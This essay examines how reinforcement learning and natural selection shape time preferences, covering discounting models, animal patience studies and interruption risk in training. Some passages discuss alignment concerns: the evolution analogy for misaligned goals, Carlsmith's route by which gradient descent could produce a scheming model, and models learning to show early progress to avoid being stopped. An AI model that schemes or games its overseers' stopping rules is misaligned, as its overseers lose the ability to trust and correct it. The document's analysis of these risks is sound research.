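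Similar loops are possible without any change to the weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a memory store that all running copies of a model can read and write. A note written early can influence many copies, which may write similar notes before a slower copy has written anything. The habit of working quickly can spread this way even if no copy values the future less. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* expects processes like human cultural evolution to explain much of what motivates AI systems once models can stay coherent long enough. It says current models tend to lose coherence in very long contexts.

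Mathematical work on groups of learners suggests that this kind of selection does not require births and deaths. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation very similar to the replicator equation for a population whose members learn individually, with random changes in their policies acting as mutations. A policy's average reward can depend on how other agents learn, so the advantage of acting early may change as more agents do it.

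With continual learning, a model would keep training while in use. According to a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, if selection continues throughout deployment, a prediction about a model's motives has to specify a time. Quick successes could also change the model's behaviour before slow ones arrive, much as early offspring can reproduce before later ones are born.

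### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Writers on AI have long argued over what evolution implies about training, mostly without discussing time preference. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system towards a goal does not reliably give it that goal. Their example is that evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the character who defends the comparison says human evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. He accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection but thinks the differences don't affect his conclusions.

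Critics dispute both the contraception example and the comparison between evolution and training. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution's success should be judged by its overall score, and that contraception is only a detail. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive in 2026, because people also need other motives to keep their children alive. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison, since breeders, like developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward.

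The argument about discount rates rests on the equations above, which require only that behaviour with a higher return becomes more probable. This is a weaker claim than either side makes, and it is as true of breeding as of wild populations. The comparison with breeding also helps, because it traces a model's time preferences to choices that developers make, such as when episodes end and what earns a reward. The equations don't establish that a model's goals will match the favoured behaviour, and the differences between evolution and training matter more for that step.

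### Blind mutation and directed gradients

Mutations are random with respect to what an animal needs, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction of change for every weight. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* predicts that this difference will make training much better at removing unwanted behaviour. It may also make training better at fitting a model's behaviour to the rewards, including their timing.

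*Direct From Darwin* (2026) argues that random mutation does not make evolution as a whole directionless. It cites an equation by the biologist Russell Lande, in which a population's average traits change in a direction that increases the logarithm of average fitness, at a speed that depends on how much heritable variation there is. This is gradient ascent, even though individual mutations are random. The paper also cites a class of evolutionary algorithms that becomes equivalent, in a mathematical limit, to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) likewise describes both learning and natural selection with a single equation.

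Reinforcement learning is also less directed than the contrast suggests. The algorithm can calculate how to make a sampled response more probable, but it gets no information about the reward for responses the model never tries. If a model waits in 5 percent of its responses and GRPO samples them in groups of eight per prompt, about two thirds of the groups will contain no example of waiting. If the model never waits, training cannot reinforce waiting, however large the reward. Rad and colleagues add that small groups cause random fluctuations like genetic drift (chance changes in how common genes are in a small population), and that the typical size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

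Both processes also change designs in small steps. Carlsmith raises this as a difficulty for one route to scheming, in which gradient descent would have to turn a model that ignores the future beyond the episode into a schemer through small changes that each improve reward. Training may therefore not reach a design even if that design would get more reward.

### Preferences from before the rewards

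Pretraining on human writing may already have made a language model able to act both patiently and impatiently. Reinforcement learning then mostly changes which it does. In a simple example of such a shift, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labelled B.

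The starting point can matter even more when two ways of behaving earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient then widens the lead of whichever was more probable at the start. Suppose a model begins with a 30 percent chance of a hurried approach that works, 20 percent of a patient one that works equally well, and 50 percent of one that fails. According to their equations, when the failing approach has fallen to 1 percent, the hurried one has risen to about 82 percent and the patient one has dropped to 17. Under the replicator equation, the two would have kept their original ratio of three to two. Rad and colleagues find a similar winner-take-all effect in GRPO. A model can therefore leave training with a marked tendency to hurry, even though hurrying earned no more reward than patience.

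Starting points matter in biology as well, since selection can only act on existing variation. But a steady difference in reward can overcome a strong initial tendency. Under the natural gradient with a learning rate of 1, a model that initially waits 1 percent of the time needs 23 updates to reach 50 percent if waiting earns 0.2 more reward. Pretraining should therefore matter most for time preferences that barely affect reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that pretraining still substantially influences current models after reinforcement learning, but that the role of imitation will probably shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning.

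### A habit of waiting or a concern for the future

Training that makes a model wait may have taught it only a habit, such as running the tests before submitting code. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that different motives can produce identical behaviour in training and very different behaviour after release.

Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how narrow the effect of training can be. They built a model from three policies. Each policy answered questions labelled with years up to its cutoff, which was 2024, 2025 or 2026, and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 shifted the model mostly to the second policy, and further training on questions labelled 2026 shifted it to the third. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. They designed the policies to behave this way, so the result shows that training can have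 such a narrow effect, but not how often it does. Similarly, a model could wait on the kinds of task where training rewarded waiting and hurry on others.

Animals raise the same problem. A forager that stays at a food patch for the right length of time may be following a simple rule that fails in a laboratory. The biological models predict behaviour in the conditions where selection took place, and are less informative about behaviour elsewhere.

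How general a model's time preferences become may depend on how varied its training is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a collection of narrow habits does badly whenever a new task rewards something none of them covers, so varied training should strengthen more general motives. It adds that training may well be uniform enough for narrow habits to suffice. In that case, a model trained with delayed rewards only in coding tasks could be patient with code and show no consistent discount rate elsewhere.

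## When does selection favour waiting?

Some cicadas spend 17 years underground before they breed. Because selection discounts late births, such a long wait can evolve only if it brings a benefit, such as a larger body that produces more young. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule, waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows proportionally faster than the discount rate. If the discount rate is population growth plus mortality, the rule gives the age at which an animal should start to breed.

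### The best age to start breeding

Suppose an animal has no offspring until it matures at age τ and then has m offspring a year until it dies. The longer it takes to mature, the larger m is. Juveniles die at rate μJ and adults at rate μA, and the population grows at rate r.

A newborn reaches age τ with probability e^(−μJτ), and population growth reduces the weight of births at that age by a further factor of e^(−rτ). After maturity, the weight of each year's births goes on falling at the rate r + μA, so the births still to come are worth m/(r + μA) in total. In a steadily growing population, the discounted births over a whole life add up to one, which is Ronald Fisher's loan condition. Therefore

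m × e^(−(r + μJ)τ) / (r + μA) = 1

Selection favours the age at maturity that makes r as large as possible. At that age, a slightly earlier or later start makes no difference to r, so r can be treated as constant when taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to τ. The result is

m′/m = r + μJ

where m′ is the amount by which m rises per year of delay. Adult mortality has dropped out. An animal that delays maturity by a year runs an extra year of juvenile risk, but it can expect the same number of years as an adult whenever it matures.

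If m rises in proportion to the age at maturity, τ, then m′/m is 1/τ. The best age to mature is then 20 years if the combined rate is 0.05 a year, and 10 years if it is 0.10.

Adult mortality can still affect the timing indirectly, by changing r. The figures below assume that m is 0.0068 times the age at maturity.

| Juvenile mortality | Adult mortality | Population growth | Best age at maturity |
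|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 20 |
| 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.009 | 12 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.009 | 32 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.040 | 20 |

Higher adult mortality favours later maturity, because it slows population growth and so reduces the discount on late births. If mortality rises equally at all ages, the best age to mature stays the same, as in Robson and Samuelson's model. If crowding holds the population constant by cutting all birth rates by the same proportion, the growth rate r is zero and adult mortality has no effect on the best age to mature.

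Tannira and Bettencourt apply the same rule to body size. An animal that turns energy into offspring at a fixed rate should put all its energy into growth until the extra energy from each added unit of body mass falls to the discount rate, and then stop growing. In a standard model of growth, adult weight is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the sum of the discount rate and the energy needed to maintain each unit of body mass. Halving that sum makes the adult 16 times as heavy.

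### Why the young should be impatient for food

How an animal should value food at different ages is a separate problem. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2008) studies it with a model in which an animal divides its energy between growing, staying alive and having offspring. The best plan can be to grow without breeding and then breed without growing, which is roughly what most mammals, birds and insects do.

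In the first stage, the discount rate depends on the return from growth. An animal that eats more now will soon be larger, and a larger body can collect more food, which allows further growth. Food that comes later has less time to compound in this way. Neither mortality nor population growth enters the formula.

Juvenile mortality still appears in the formula for the age at maturity, because delaying maturity by a year adds a year of risk. Moving a meal from age 3 to age 5 adds no risk, since the animal has to survive until maturity for either meal to matter.

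In the second stage, the discount rate is mortality plus population growth plus the rate at which the energy needed for a birth rises with age. Mortality and the energy needed for a birth both rise in old age. Chu and colleagues therefore expect discounting to follow a U shape, steep at birth, gentlest around maturity or a little later, and steeper again in old age. Discounting falls in the first half of the U only if growth brings smaller returns as the body nears its adult size. The age of the low point is less certain, since the rates Rogers calculated for women in Utah were still falling in their late thirties.

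A young animal would gain by borrowing food and repaying it as an adult, but selection would remove any tendency to repay. When parents feed their young, each animal receives food as a juvenile and gives food as a parent, so no animal has to repay a loan.

Suppose a population is constant and half of all five-year-olds live to be thirty. There are then two five-year-olds for every thirty-year-old, so for each child to receive one unit of food, each adult must give two. This arrangement spreads if receiving one unit at five adds more to a newborn's expected offspring than giving up two units at thirty takes away, allowing for the chance of dying in between.

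If nothing limited such transfers, they would increase until the discount rate at every age equalled the population growth rate, which is about zero in the long run. Chu and colleagues expect parental care to flatten the U without removing it, because fathers may be unsure which children are theirs, and because dependent young may die when a parent does, wasting the food already given to them. Such transfers are unusually extensive in humans, as hunter-gatherer children depend on food from others until about age 20.

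Robson and colleagues also found that mortality and population growth do not set the discount rate of the young. Among adults in their model, the rate depends partly on whether resources are rising or falling. A young adult who will have more food next year can feed next year's offspring better, so an extra unit of food would do less good then than now. She should discount more steeply than mortality and population growth imply, and an older adult with shrinking resources should discount less steeply. This could explain part of the gap between predicted and measured human discount rates, which they found mainly in children and younger adults.

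### A better option that selection cannot reach

These results assume that selection finds the best plan. Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, simulated a case where it often doesn't. Their population has up to 500 agents, each with an inherited position on a line. Survival and reproduction peak at two positions, one near the starting point and one further away. Offspring land close to their parent, and the population can only move forward. The researchers raised the far peak in steps, up to 20 times the height of the near one, and ran each version for 5,000 generations.

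When the far peak was twice as distant as the near one, it had to be about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high before the population moved on to it. At three or four times the distance, it had to be up to 20 times as high. Uncertainty made the move harder. Without it, populations could reach a peak four times as far away as the near one, which was about the greatest distance tested. When the far peak was sometimes missing, the average fell to 2.3 times the near peak's distance at medium uncertainty and 1.4 times at the highest. When the far peak was sometimes lower rather than missing, the averages were 3.8 and 2.3.

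Villmoare and colleagues think this explains impatience across the animal kingdom, but no agent in the simulation waits for anything or chooses between an early and a late reward. Distance along the line stands for time, and populations get stuck because the positions between the peaks are worse than the near peak. We can therefore learn little from the simulation about how steeply an animal should discount, but it illustrates how selection that works through small changes can miss a better option.

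### Patience in monkeys and apes

If waiting for food benefits a species in its natural habitat, selection should make the species more patient. *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys* (Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser, 2005) compares two closely related species. Common marmosets spend about 70 percent of their feeding time on gum, which they get by scratching bark and waiting for the gum to flow. Cotton-top tamarins concentrate on insects, which they have to catch quickly. A close relative of the tamarins spends only 14 percent of its feeding time on gum.

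Six tamarins and five marmosets chose between two food pellets immediately and six after a delay. If an animal preferred the six pellets, the researchers added a second to the delay in the next session, and if it preferred the two, they subtracted a second. They continued until it chose both equally often. Tamarins reached this point at an average delay of 7.9 seconds and marmosets at 14.4. Every marmoset waited longer than every tamarin.

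A tamarin that maximised food per second, counting the time it takes to eat, would have waited 8.6 seconds, and a marmoset 6.6. The tamarins came close to this prediction, but the marmosets waited more than twice as long as predicted. Stevens and colleagues infer that selection probably made marmosets more patient. All the animals were born in captivity and had no relevant foraging experience, so practice at collecting gum cannot account for the difference.

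Two species provide only one comparison, though. Their similar brain-to-body ratios, group sizes and mating systems rule out some other explanations, but marmosets may simply value six pellets more than three times as much as two. Stevens and colleagues think this is unlikely but hard to exclude.

Body size is a rival explanation for differences among primates more generally. Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, compared 13 species using a method that accounts for the possibility that closely related species may be similarly patient because of a common ancestor. A combined measure of body mass, brain size, lifespan and home range predicted how long a species would wait, but neither group size nor brain size relative to body size did. The four traits in the combined measure were too closely correlated to separate their effects, so longer lives, slower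 metabolism or larger brains could each be responsible.

The analysis didn't test diet. Marmosets weigh less than tamarins, so body weight alone would predict that marmosets wait less, but the experiment found the opposite. Diet may explain differences between close relatives even if body weight explains more of the overall pattern.

Chimpanzees and bonobos offer another close comparison. Chimpanzees hunt more, and Stevens cites an average of 21 minutes between the start of a hunt and the capture. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes* (2013), chimpanzees chose to wait one minute for a larger reward in 64 percent of trials, compared with 55 percent for bonobos. With a two-minute delay, the figures were 55 and 47 percent. The difference is in the expected direction but much smaller than the one between the monkeys.

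### Farming and long-term orientation

Human societies may show a similar pattern, but culture is harder to rule out as the cause. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, asked whether people today are more oriented to the long term in places where farming once gave a higher return on investment. A farmer gives up seed, land and labour now for a harvest months later, so a better harvest makes waiting more worthwhile.

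Regions with good harvests could differ in many other ways, so Galor and Özak used the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. New crops changed the harvest a region could expect, and the change depended on how well they suited its climate, not on how patient its people already were. They found that conditions favouring a higher return had a lasting positive effect on long-term orientation.

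They attribute this to selection, adaptation and learning together. Parents who did well by planning ahead could have taught their children to do the same, with no genetic change. Roughly 500 years is only about 20 human generations, and customs can spread much faster than genes.

Salali and Migliano (2015), in *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions*, propose another social explanation, in which how much a patient person gains depends on what others allow them to keep. They studied Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers and neighbouring farmers. They argue that where people can't store food and must share what they have, steep discounting helps prevent anyone from accumulating wealth and supports the sharing everyone relies on in bad times. Storage makes saving worthwhile and favours lower discount rates.

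### When impatience pays

Other people can make patience a disadvantage even when investment is productive. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015) show this in *Evolution of Impatience* with a game between Farmers and Sheriffs. A Farmer starts with a bushel of wheat, decides how much to plant and harvests the crop in the next period. If the Farmer meets a Sheriff, the Sheriff invests some wheat in the means of punishment and demands a payment. A Farmer who refuses is punished one period after the harvest.

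A patient Farmer plants more but also cares more about a later punishment, so the Sheriff can demand more. Suppose that planting k bushels yields a harvest of √k, and that a Sheriff who invests k bushels in punishment can destroy 1.2√k. A Farmer who doesn't discount plants a quarter of a bushel and gains a quarter after subtracting the seed. A Farmer who gives each period half the weight of the one before gains 0.19. A patient Sheriff demands 0.72 bushels from the patient Farmer and 0.18 from the impatient one, so the impatient Farmer does better on average if the chance of meeting a Sheriff is above about 12 percent.

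In the model, evolutionary success depends on the total wheat an individual gets, with no discount for wheat that arrives later. Sheriffs evolve to be more patient, because patient Sheriffs invest more in punishment and collect more wheat. Among Farmers, impatience spreads when Sheriffs are common and patience spreads when they are rare, and under some conditions patient and impatient Farmers both persist. The population as a whole would do better if Farmers were patient and Sheriffs were too impatient to invest in punishment.

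The result holds only if Sheriffs can observe how patient a Farmer is or infer it, perhaps from the behaviour of the Farmer's parents. If they can't, they make the same demand of every Farmer, and the patient Farmer does better by planting the right amount.

Judging by the game, something similar could happen when developers train several models together and some can threaten others with later losses. A model that ignored such threats could get more reward if its opponents had learned that threatening it was useless. This pressure should be absent from most single-model tasks, because they have no opponent that adjusts its demands to the model's patience.

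### What deferred payoffs should do in training

Within a single episode, the waiting rule predicts that training will select policies that wait when waiting raises the payoff. When gamma is 1 and there is no risk of interruption, the discount rate is zero, so the model should wait as long as the reward keeps growing. This is an inference from the rule and from the way training reinforces higher returns.

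Suppose a model has 100 steps and can build a tool before using it to earn reward. If the reward per step of use is proportional to the time spent building the tool, the model earns most by building for 50 steps and using the tool for 50. Building for only 10 steps would earn 36 percent as much. Training should then favour a long period without reward, much as selection favours a long childhood.

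Exploration can also be a form of waiting, since an agent gives up some reward now for information it can use later. In an example based on Tannira and Bettencourt's analysis, an agent has a familiar method that earns 0.5 per use. There is a 10 percent chance that a new method earns 1 on every use, and a 90 percent chance that it always earns nothing. Trying the new method once earns 0.4 less on average than using the familiar one, but it adds an average of 0.05 to every later use. If the agent doesn't discount, the trial is worthwhile when more than eight uses remain after it. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.85, it is never worthwhile, however long the episode lasts.

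Training may still fail to find the better policy if waiting part of the way earns no reward. Suppose a model can stop at once for a reward of 1 or continue for ten steps for a reward of 3, but gets nothing if it stops in between. If it continues with the same 50 percent probability at every step, it completes the wait about once in a thousand attempts. Policy-gradient training would then make it less likely to continue. Training would make continuing more likely only if the starting probability were above about 69 percent. But if each extra step adds 0.2 to the reward, continuing is better at every step, and training should favour it from the start. Developers can therefore affect how patiently a model behaves by rewarding partial progress, without changing the final reward.

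### General patience or knowing when to wait

A model that learns to defer may have become more patient in general, or it may have learned to recognise when waiting is worthwhile. The animal evidence is mixed. The marmosets' patience extended from gum to laboratory pellets, but Stevens and colleagues doubt that it must extend beyond food. Selection could act separately on how animals value delayed food and delayed mating.

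Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, found that patience differed even between two tasks involving food. Four rhesus monkeys made standard choices between early and late rewards, mixed with a computer task in which they decided when to leave a food patch. They were more patient in the foraging task. A formula for optimal foraging predicted their behaviour in that task well, while discount rates estimated from the standard choices predicted it poorly. A monkey's patience in one task on a given day was also unrelated to its patience in the other. The result needs caution because the study used only four animals, but it is evidence against a single discount rate that governs everything a monkey does.

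When waiting always earns more in training, a model that waits blindly does as well as one that first checks whether waiting is worthwhile, so the reward can't distinguish them. Adding tasks where hurrying earns more would penalise blind waiting, provided the prompt shows which kind of task it is. A model that reads the prompt correctly would earn full reward even if it had also become more patient in general.

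An experiment could separate these two by training four copies of a model. Two copies would get prompts that show whether waiting earns more reward, and the other two would not. Within each pair, waiting would earn more in 80 percent of tasks for one copy and in 20 percent for the other. The researchers would then test all four on unfamiliar tasks that explicitly state the rewards and delays, such as a choice between 10 points now and 12 after five more steps.

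If training mainly teaches a model to recognise when waiting is the better choice, all four copies should choose alike once they have this information. If it produces general patience, the copies trained mostly on waiting should wait more, whether or not their training prompts were informative. If only the two copies trained with uninformative prompts differ from each other, that would suggest that a general tendency develops when a model can't distinguish the tasks.

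A copy that waits more might do so only because it distrusts the stated payoffs. Researchers could check for this by adapting the monkey experiment. They would lengthen the delay until the model chose both options equally often, then repeat the test with different rewards and topics. A general discount rate should give consistent results across topics, while a mistaken belief about one kind of task should mainly affect similar tasks.

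## Does the risk of interruption make a learner impatient?

A model may choose 10 points now over 12 points in five steps' time because it could be interrupted before then. When episodes can end early, training favours early rewards even if gamma is 1. How steeply the model should discount, and whether its discount rate should fall as the delay grows, depends on how much information it can get about the risk of interruption.

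### Known and unknown risks

An agent with a constant hazard rate λ survives for t steps with probability e^(−λt). If it knows λ, it weights a reward t steps away by that same probability. With a hazard rate of 0.1 per step, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.37, and one 100 steps away has a weight of 0.00005.

Sozou considered an agent that knows the hazard rate is constant but not how high it is. Such an agent has to average its chance of survival over all the rates it considers possible. Sozou assumed that low rates are more likely than high ones, with a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k. The average chance of surviving for t steps is then

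∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic discount function. With k at 0.1, the mean hazard rate is the same as before, but the weight is 0.50 at ten steps and 0.09 at 100. The distant reward counts about 2,000 times as much as it does under a known hazard.

To see why, take a simpler case. Suppose that of 1,000 episodes, half carry no risk and half have a 20 percent chance of ending at each step. The average risk at the first step is 10 percent. After ten steps, all 500 safe episodes are still running but only about 54 of the dangerous ones are, so the average risk has dropped to about 2 percent. The average falls because most of the dangerous episodes have ended, even though the risk within each remaining episode is unchanged. An agent that is still running at a distant date is probably in a safe episode,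 so one more step of delay adds little risk.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives a more general formula. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate follow a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the discount function is (1 + t/β)^(−α). The mean hazard rate starts at α/β and falls to α/(β + t) after the agent has survived for t steps. Sozou's case is α = 1 and β = 1/k, so with k = 0.1 the expected hazard halves after ten steps. An agent with α = 10 and β = 100 also starts with an expected rate of 0.1 but is much surer of it. It gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of only 0.001, which is much closer to the result for a known hazard than Sozou's case is.

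The exact hyperbola depends on Sozou's choice of distribution, but the discount rate also falls under other distributions. Fedus and colleagues also give the formula for an agent that considers every hazard rate between zero and some maximum equally likely. If the maximum is 0.2, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.43, and one 100 steps away has a weight of 0.05.

### Why the agent keeps to its plan

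Suppose an agent with k = 0.1 can choose between 10 points at one time and 15 points ten steps later. Its choice depends on when the rewards are due and on whether it learns from having survived.

| Time of choice | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, rewards due now and in 10 steps | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |
| At the start, rewards due in 30 and 40 steps | 2.5 | 3 | Wait for the 15 |
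| After 30 steps, having learned from survival | 10 | 12 | Wait for the 15 |
| After 30 steps, having learned nothing | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

The agent in the third row doesn't change its mind when the time comes, although the first two rows look like the preference reversal that experimenters find in people. It had a one in four chance of surviving for 30 steps and a one in five chance of surviving for 40. Having survived for 30, it therefore has a 0.8 chance of surviving for ten more. Only an agent that started again with its original beliefs, as in the last row, would abandon its plan.

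"Preference reversal" can therefore mean two different things. An agent may give different answers to two questions asked at the same time, or it may change its answer to one question as time passes. The essay *Hyperbolic discounting* concludes from Sozou's result that hyperbolic discounting might be rational after all. The result justifies giving different answers to the two questions, but it doesn't justify changing an answer as time passes.

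Dasgupta and Maskin made this objection in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) with an example about taxes. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, many would like to put it off. If people discounted only because the task might disappear, they should think that less likely when the task is still there in late March. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that they should then be even more determined to do it on 1 April. In the example with points, however, the value of waiting is 1.2 times the value of not waiting both at the start and after 30 steps, so the preference stays the same.

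*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) splits the discount rate into the hazard rate and pure time preference, which is the discounting an agent would apply to a reward that was certain to arrive. Halevy proved that an agent who updates its beliefs correctly will keep to its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential. The hazard rate can follow any pattern. If it falls over time, the agent will look like a hyperbolic discounter in a single interview while still keeping to its plans. All the experiments Halevy knew of had questioned people at a single point in time, so they could not show whether anyone would later change their plans.

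Halevy also considered actual mortality, which rises with age after childhood and so seems to predict growing impatience. But people don't know how frail they are, and each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. If this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, the hazard rate they should expect falls over time.

Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proved a general result about hazard explanations. If the chance of receiving a reward falls steadily from one towards zero as the delay grows, an agent that maximises expected utility, weighting each outcome by its probability, will never change its mind. This holds whether the hazard rate is constant, falling or unknown.

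Saito's theorem also identifies a kind of agent that would change its mind. In the example above, the choice at the start is between a 25 percent chance of 10 points and a 20 percent chance of 15. After 30 steps, it is between a certain 10 and an 80 percent chance of 15. Both probabilities have quadrupled, so an expected-utility maximiser ranks the options as before. Many people, however, would take the certain 10 but prefer the 20 percent chance of 15 to the 25 percent chance of 10. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. Saito proved that, if time is continuous, agents show this effect if and only if they discount hyperbolically, in the sense that they change their minds.

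In *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, Luhmann and Bixter (2014) tested whether people believe that hazards fall. They asked students how likely various situations were to continue, such as a place on a college course staying open after it had been open for 12 weeks. The average estimate rose from 48 percent for situations that had lasted a short time to 50 percent for a medium time and 53 percent for a long time, though the difference between short and medium was not statistically significant. These beliefs could help explain why people are more patient about distant pairs of rewards, but not why someone breaks a New Year's resolution, which is one of Luhmann and Bixter's own examples.

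### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin explain changes of mind without giving up expected utility. In their model, a reward may arrive earlier than expected. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip the fruit before it ripens. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and will ripen by day 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and will ripen by day 10. Each bush has a 5 percent chance of ripening on any earlier day, and the hazard rate from crows is 0.1 a day.

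At the start, the blackberries are worth 7.0 and the raspberries 6.5, largely because the blackberries have ten days in which they could ripen early. After four days without ripe fruit, the blackberries are worth about 8.8 and the raspberries 9.1. The bird should now switch to the raspberries, because the blackberries have less chance of ripening early than they did and the raspberries are nearly due anyway. If both bushes always ripened on their due dates, the bird's ranking would never change.

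Saito's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the timing of rewards is certain. Switching is also the right decision for the bird. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that natural selection gave animals urges suited to such conditions, and that these urges mislead them in experiments where rewards come at fixed times. Pigeons can learn to overcome these urges by committing in advance to the larger reward. The result depends on which rewards can come early. If, during some period, only the nearer reward could arrive early, waiting through that period in vain would make it less attractive.

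### What random interruption teaches a model

The same mathematics applies to an episode that may end at random. Fedus and colleagues show that a policy has the same expected return whether its rewards are discounted by gamma or left undiscounted in an episode that has a probability of 1 − gamma of ending at each step. A 10 percent risk of interruption per step therefore has the same effect on training as a gamma of 0.9. Unlike uniform mortality in a growing population, this risk doesn't cancel out.

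They extend this result to hyperbolic discounting. If training draws a hazard rate from Sozou's distribution at the start of each episode and hides it from the model, a policy's expected undiscounted return is the same as its expected hyperbolically discounted return without interruptions. The rate must stay the same for the whole episode, because if training draws a new rate at every step, surviving one step gives no information about the next, and the weight on a reward falls by the same proportion with each step of delay. The table shows the weights when the mean rate is 0.1.

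| Delay in steps | Known, constant rate | New rate every step | One hidden rate per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.09 |

If the model could see the rate for each episode, it should discount exponentially, gently in safe episodes and steeply in dangerous ones.

With one hidden rate per episode, training should also make the model more patient as an episode goes on, even if the model never calculates any probabilities. At the start, waiting for 15 points earns an average of only 7.5, so training favours taking 10 immediately. Among episodes that reach step 30, 80 percent reach step 40, so waiting at step 30 earns an average of 12 and training favours it. This is an inference from the equations, and it requires that the model can tell how long the episode has lasted. If it can't, training can favour taking the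 10 every time. For example, if half of all episodes are set to offer the choice at the start and half at step 30, only a quarter of the second group last long enough to offer it. Taking the 10 every time then earns an average of 6.25 points per episode, and waiting every time earns 5.25.

Schultheis and colleagues found the same growth in patience when they computed optimal policies for simulated agents with uncertain hazard rates. In one task, an agent could spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. In another, it could move to a small reward nearby or a large one further away. In both tasks, the optimal agent first chose the quick reward and later switched to the delayed one. With exponential discounting, the optimal policy didn't change over time. Schultheis and colleagues call the switch a preference reversal, but it is the opposite of the human one, in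 which people become less patient as a reward gets close.

They also found that uncertainty about the hazard rate can make an agent's expected total reward infinite. If an agent collects one point per step for as long as it survives, its expected total is about ten points when the hazard rate is known to be 0.1. Under Sozou's distribution with the same mean rate, the expected total is infinite because the distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero. A maximum episode length avoids this problem.

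### Crashes, deadlines and other endings

Many interruptions in a training run come at a fixed deadline, such as a maximum number of steps or turns, rather than at random. Delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward that arrives by the deadline, but a reward due after it is worth nothing. If every episode stops after 50 steps, a model choosing between 10 points now and 15 points ten steps later should wait at any step up to 40 and take the 10 points from step 41 on. It becomes impatient near the end, whereas a model facing a constant but unknown risk of interruption becomes more patient.

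Developers can also vary the limit between tasks without telling the model. If the limit is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100 steps, the chance that the next step is the last rises from one in 100 at the start to one in ten when ten possible steps remain. Until about step 70, the model should choose to wait for the 15 points.

The context limit, the largest amount of text a model can process at once, has features of both a fixed deadline and a random event. It is a fixed number of tokens, but a model working on software can't know in advance how long the files and error messages it reads will be. The model may therefore reach the limit at an unpredictable step, and the risk grows as the context fills up.

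Crashes are the closest match to a constant hazard. If all tasks run on equally reliable computers, a model should discount exponentially. Sozou's case arises if some computers fail much more often than others and the model can't tell which one it is using, so that a long run without a crash suggests a reliable one. But crashes probably have little effect when they are rare. At one crash per 10,000 steps, waiting for 100 steps reduces the expected reward by only 1 percent.

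How developers treat interrupted episodes also matters. If they score a crashed episode as zero, training penalises waiting. If they discard it, the remaining episodes in which the model waited all earned the larger reward, so training favours waiting however often crashes occur. The model could then become too patient for settings where interruptions cause real losses.

Developers may also stop attempts that seem unlikely to succeed. The hazard rate then depends on what the model does. Fedus and colleagues note that their constant hazard rate leaves out this possibility. A model could reduce the risk by showing progress early, so training would favour small early results over long preparation. "Early stopping" more often means ending a whole training run once scores stop improving. That doesn't reduce the reward for episodes that have already finished, so it doesn't favour hurrying.

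### Agents with hyperbolic discounting built in

Fedus and colleagues designed an agent that discounts hyperbolically. Standard value-learning algorithms rely on exponential discounting because it lets them calculate the value of one step from the value of the next with a single gamma. A hyperbola is an average of exponential curves, so the agent learned separate value estimates for many gammas and combined them.

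They tested the method in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to follow. The first path has one step and a reward of 1, the second has four steps and a reward of 2, the third has nine steps and a reward of 3, and so on. They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard, then tested it without discounting but with a hidden hazard rate, drawn for each episode from Sozou's distribution with a mean of 0.05.

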